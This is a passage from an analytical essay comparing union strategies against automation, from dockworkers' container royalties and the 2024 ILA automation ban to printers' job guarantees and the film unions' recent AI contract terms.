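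New York employers were still paying guaranteed income in 1995, and some of it went to people the plan was not meant for. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report 2011–2012* (2012) says that workers who had joined the industry just before the guarantee began could collect pay without working, and that organised crime took money from the royalty fund. The Commission was often in conflict with the union, but it could point to federal indictments.

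USMX's *Master Contract* (2024), the agreement between the ILA and the East and Gulf Coast employers, still sets the original royalty at $1 a ton, although consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since 1960. With the other charges employers have added, the total is about $5.60 a ton, or $56 for a container holding ten tons. The money pays for yearly bonuses, health care and other benefits.

### Limits on automated terminals

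The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. The resulting contract raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years (Fortune, 2025). Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved it (FreightWaves, *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*).

The dockworkers' contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment until 30 September 2030, and bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. But it defines "fully-automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction", so employers can still add remotely operated cranes that stack containers in the yard. They need at least one operator per machine while both ships and lorries are being served, and negotiate the number locally when only ships are.

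An employer that wants other new technology must notify the union and negotiate for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining issues. If it can't, an arbitrator decides them. Except for minor changes, the employer cannot install the technology until this procedure ends. If an independent audit finds a violation, the employer pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. At that rate, Politico would have owed more than $4 million for the fifteen months its journalists waited for a ruling on AI.

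The Maritime Executive reported that the longshore union's president claimed "full protections against automation", while news agencies described a compromise that lets employers introduce technology if it does not affect jobs. The terms build on protections in earlier contracts (Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*), so those protections have survived at least one renewal.

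### The episodes compared

The table sets these cases beside the musicians' agreements.

| Case | Tool | Years held | Cause of ending | Effect on the machine | What workers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English wool finishers | Prosecutions under old statutes | About one, 1802–03 | Parliament suspended, then repealed the laws | Brief local delay at most | Nothing |
| US cinema musicians | Local contracts, often for one year | One to three, from 1927 | Owners did not renew the terms | None visible | Some idle pay |
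| US recording musicians | Royalty on records | Since 1943, in a trust since 1948 | Still running | Almost none | Pay for free concerts |
| British musicians | Limit on hours of records on radio | More than 50, to 1988 | Government and competition authority | Slowed records on legal stations | Royalties |
| Broadway musicians | Minimum orchestra size | Cut in 2003, still in force | Still running | Reduced the saving from virtual orchestras | Fewer guaranteed jobs |
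| New York printers | Contract limits on typesetting machines | About 11, 1963–74 | Traded for job guarantees | Delayed automation | The guarantee below |
| New York printers | Lifetime job guarantee | From 1974, for each printer's working life | Retirements and departures | Freed publishers to automate | Jobs for 1,785 people |
| West Coast dockworkers | Fund and income guarantee | From 1960, in changing forms | Still paying in 2020 | Sped it up | Income and pensions |
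| East Coast dockworkers | Guaranteed hours in exchange for smaller gangs | About 30 in New York | Weakened elsewhere by port competition | Made containers easier to use | High, steady pay for fewer people |
| East Coast dockworkers | Royalty on containers | Since 1960 | Still running | Little | Bonuses and health care |
| East Coast dockworkers | Ban on full automation | Current terms run 2024–30 | Still running | Blocks some automation | Crane operators' jobs |

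### Why some terms lasted

Control of a bottleneck explains much of the difference. A small group of dockworkers can stop a port, and employers can't move the port, as Capital & Main points out. New York's printers had similar power until the *News* learned to publish without them, and cinema musicians lost theirs when films began to come with recorded music. But the printers won their lifetime guarantee after their power had begun to weaken, so workers in that position can still win concessions if the employer wants a quick, peaceful change.

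Competitors outside an agreement can weaken it even where the workers are strong. Wiltshire's clothiers mechanised because clothiers in Gloucestershire had, pirate radio stations ignored the British limit on playing records, and Philadelphia's dockworkers made concessions because of competition from cheaper ports. The ILA's strongest terms apply from Maine to Texas, which leaves shipping lines fewer ways to avoid them.

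Political opposition ended the wool statutes and the limit on radio records, but it did less damage on the docks. By 1968 presidents had used emergency powers in seven Atlantic dock disputes, but those powers only postponed strikes and did not outlaw what the union won. In 2024 the ILA had the support of President-elect Donald Trump, and its leader credited him with helping to secure the contract (WorkBoat). Trump's term ends in January 2029, before the contract expires.

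Payments tied to the use of a machine have survived best. The royalties on records and shipping containers have each lasted more than 60 years. They rise with the machine's output, so the money keeps coming after the jobs have gone. But both were small, so they were easy to keep but could do little to slow the machines' spread. Limits on machine use lasted when they also suited employers, as needle time did at first, or when the work could not move, as on Broadway.

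Guarantees for named people are also easier for an employer to keep, because the cost disappears as those people retire. Such guarantees require a list of who is protected. Printers and dockworkers had these lists, but most actors move from project to project and illustrators have no register.

These explanations rest on eleven rows from two countries, and several rows concern the same union. The cases are also famous because the workers were organised well enough to strike, bargain or petition, and most displaced workers were not. Freeman reports that New York lost more than half of its 24,000 elevator operators between 1950 and 1970. Their union won severance pay, pensions and retraining but could not stop passenger-operated elevators. A fuller list would probably contain many more cases like that one, and freelancers would seldom appear in it.

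### Where the four-year AI terms fit

The film unions' AI terms combine several of the older arrangements. Actors' fees for digital replicas are tied to use, like container royalties, but a full day's pay takes away much more of the saving. Writers' staffing rules resemble Broadway's minimum orchestra sizes. The procedure for synthetic performers is like the one for new technology on the docks, except that a studio can go ahead after about 26 days without agreement, while a port operator has to wait for the arbitrator.

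The replica fees seem most likely to survive several contract renewals, at least while studios want to copy performers people recognise. The limits on synthetic performers are more vulnerable, because AI companies that haven't signed union contracts can undercut the studios, much as Gloucestershire's clothiers undercut Wiltshire's. No Hollywood union has won a guarantee like the printers'. Blizzard's game workers come closest, with extra severance and priority for other jobs, but those terms help people only after a layoff.

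The East Coast contract that first guaranteed dockworkers' income also ran for four years, but the West Coast agreement of 1960 ran for more than five and the printers' contract for eleven. The film unions will have to defend their terms sooner than the printers or the West Coast longshoremen did. Their strength will depend on whether studios can by then make popular films without actors and writers, as the *Daily News* could print without its printers in 1974. A union that expects employers to stop needing its members has reason to sell its rights early, as the West Coast longshoremen did. But the longshoremen received only about 15 cents of each dollar employers saved, and later members could not recover those rights.
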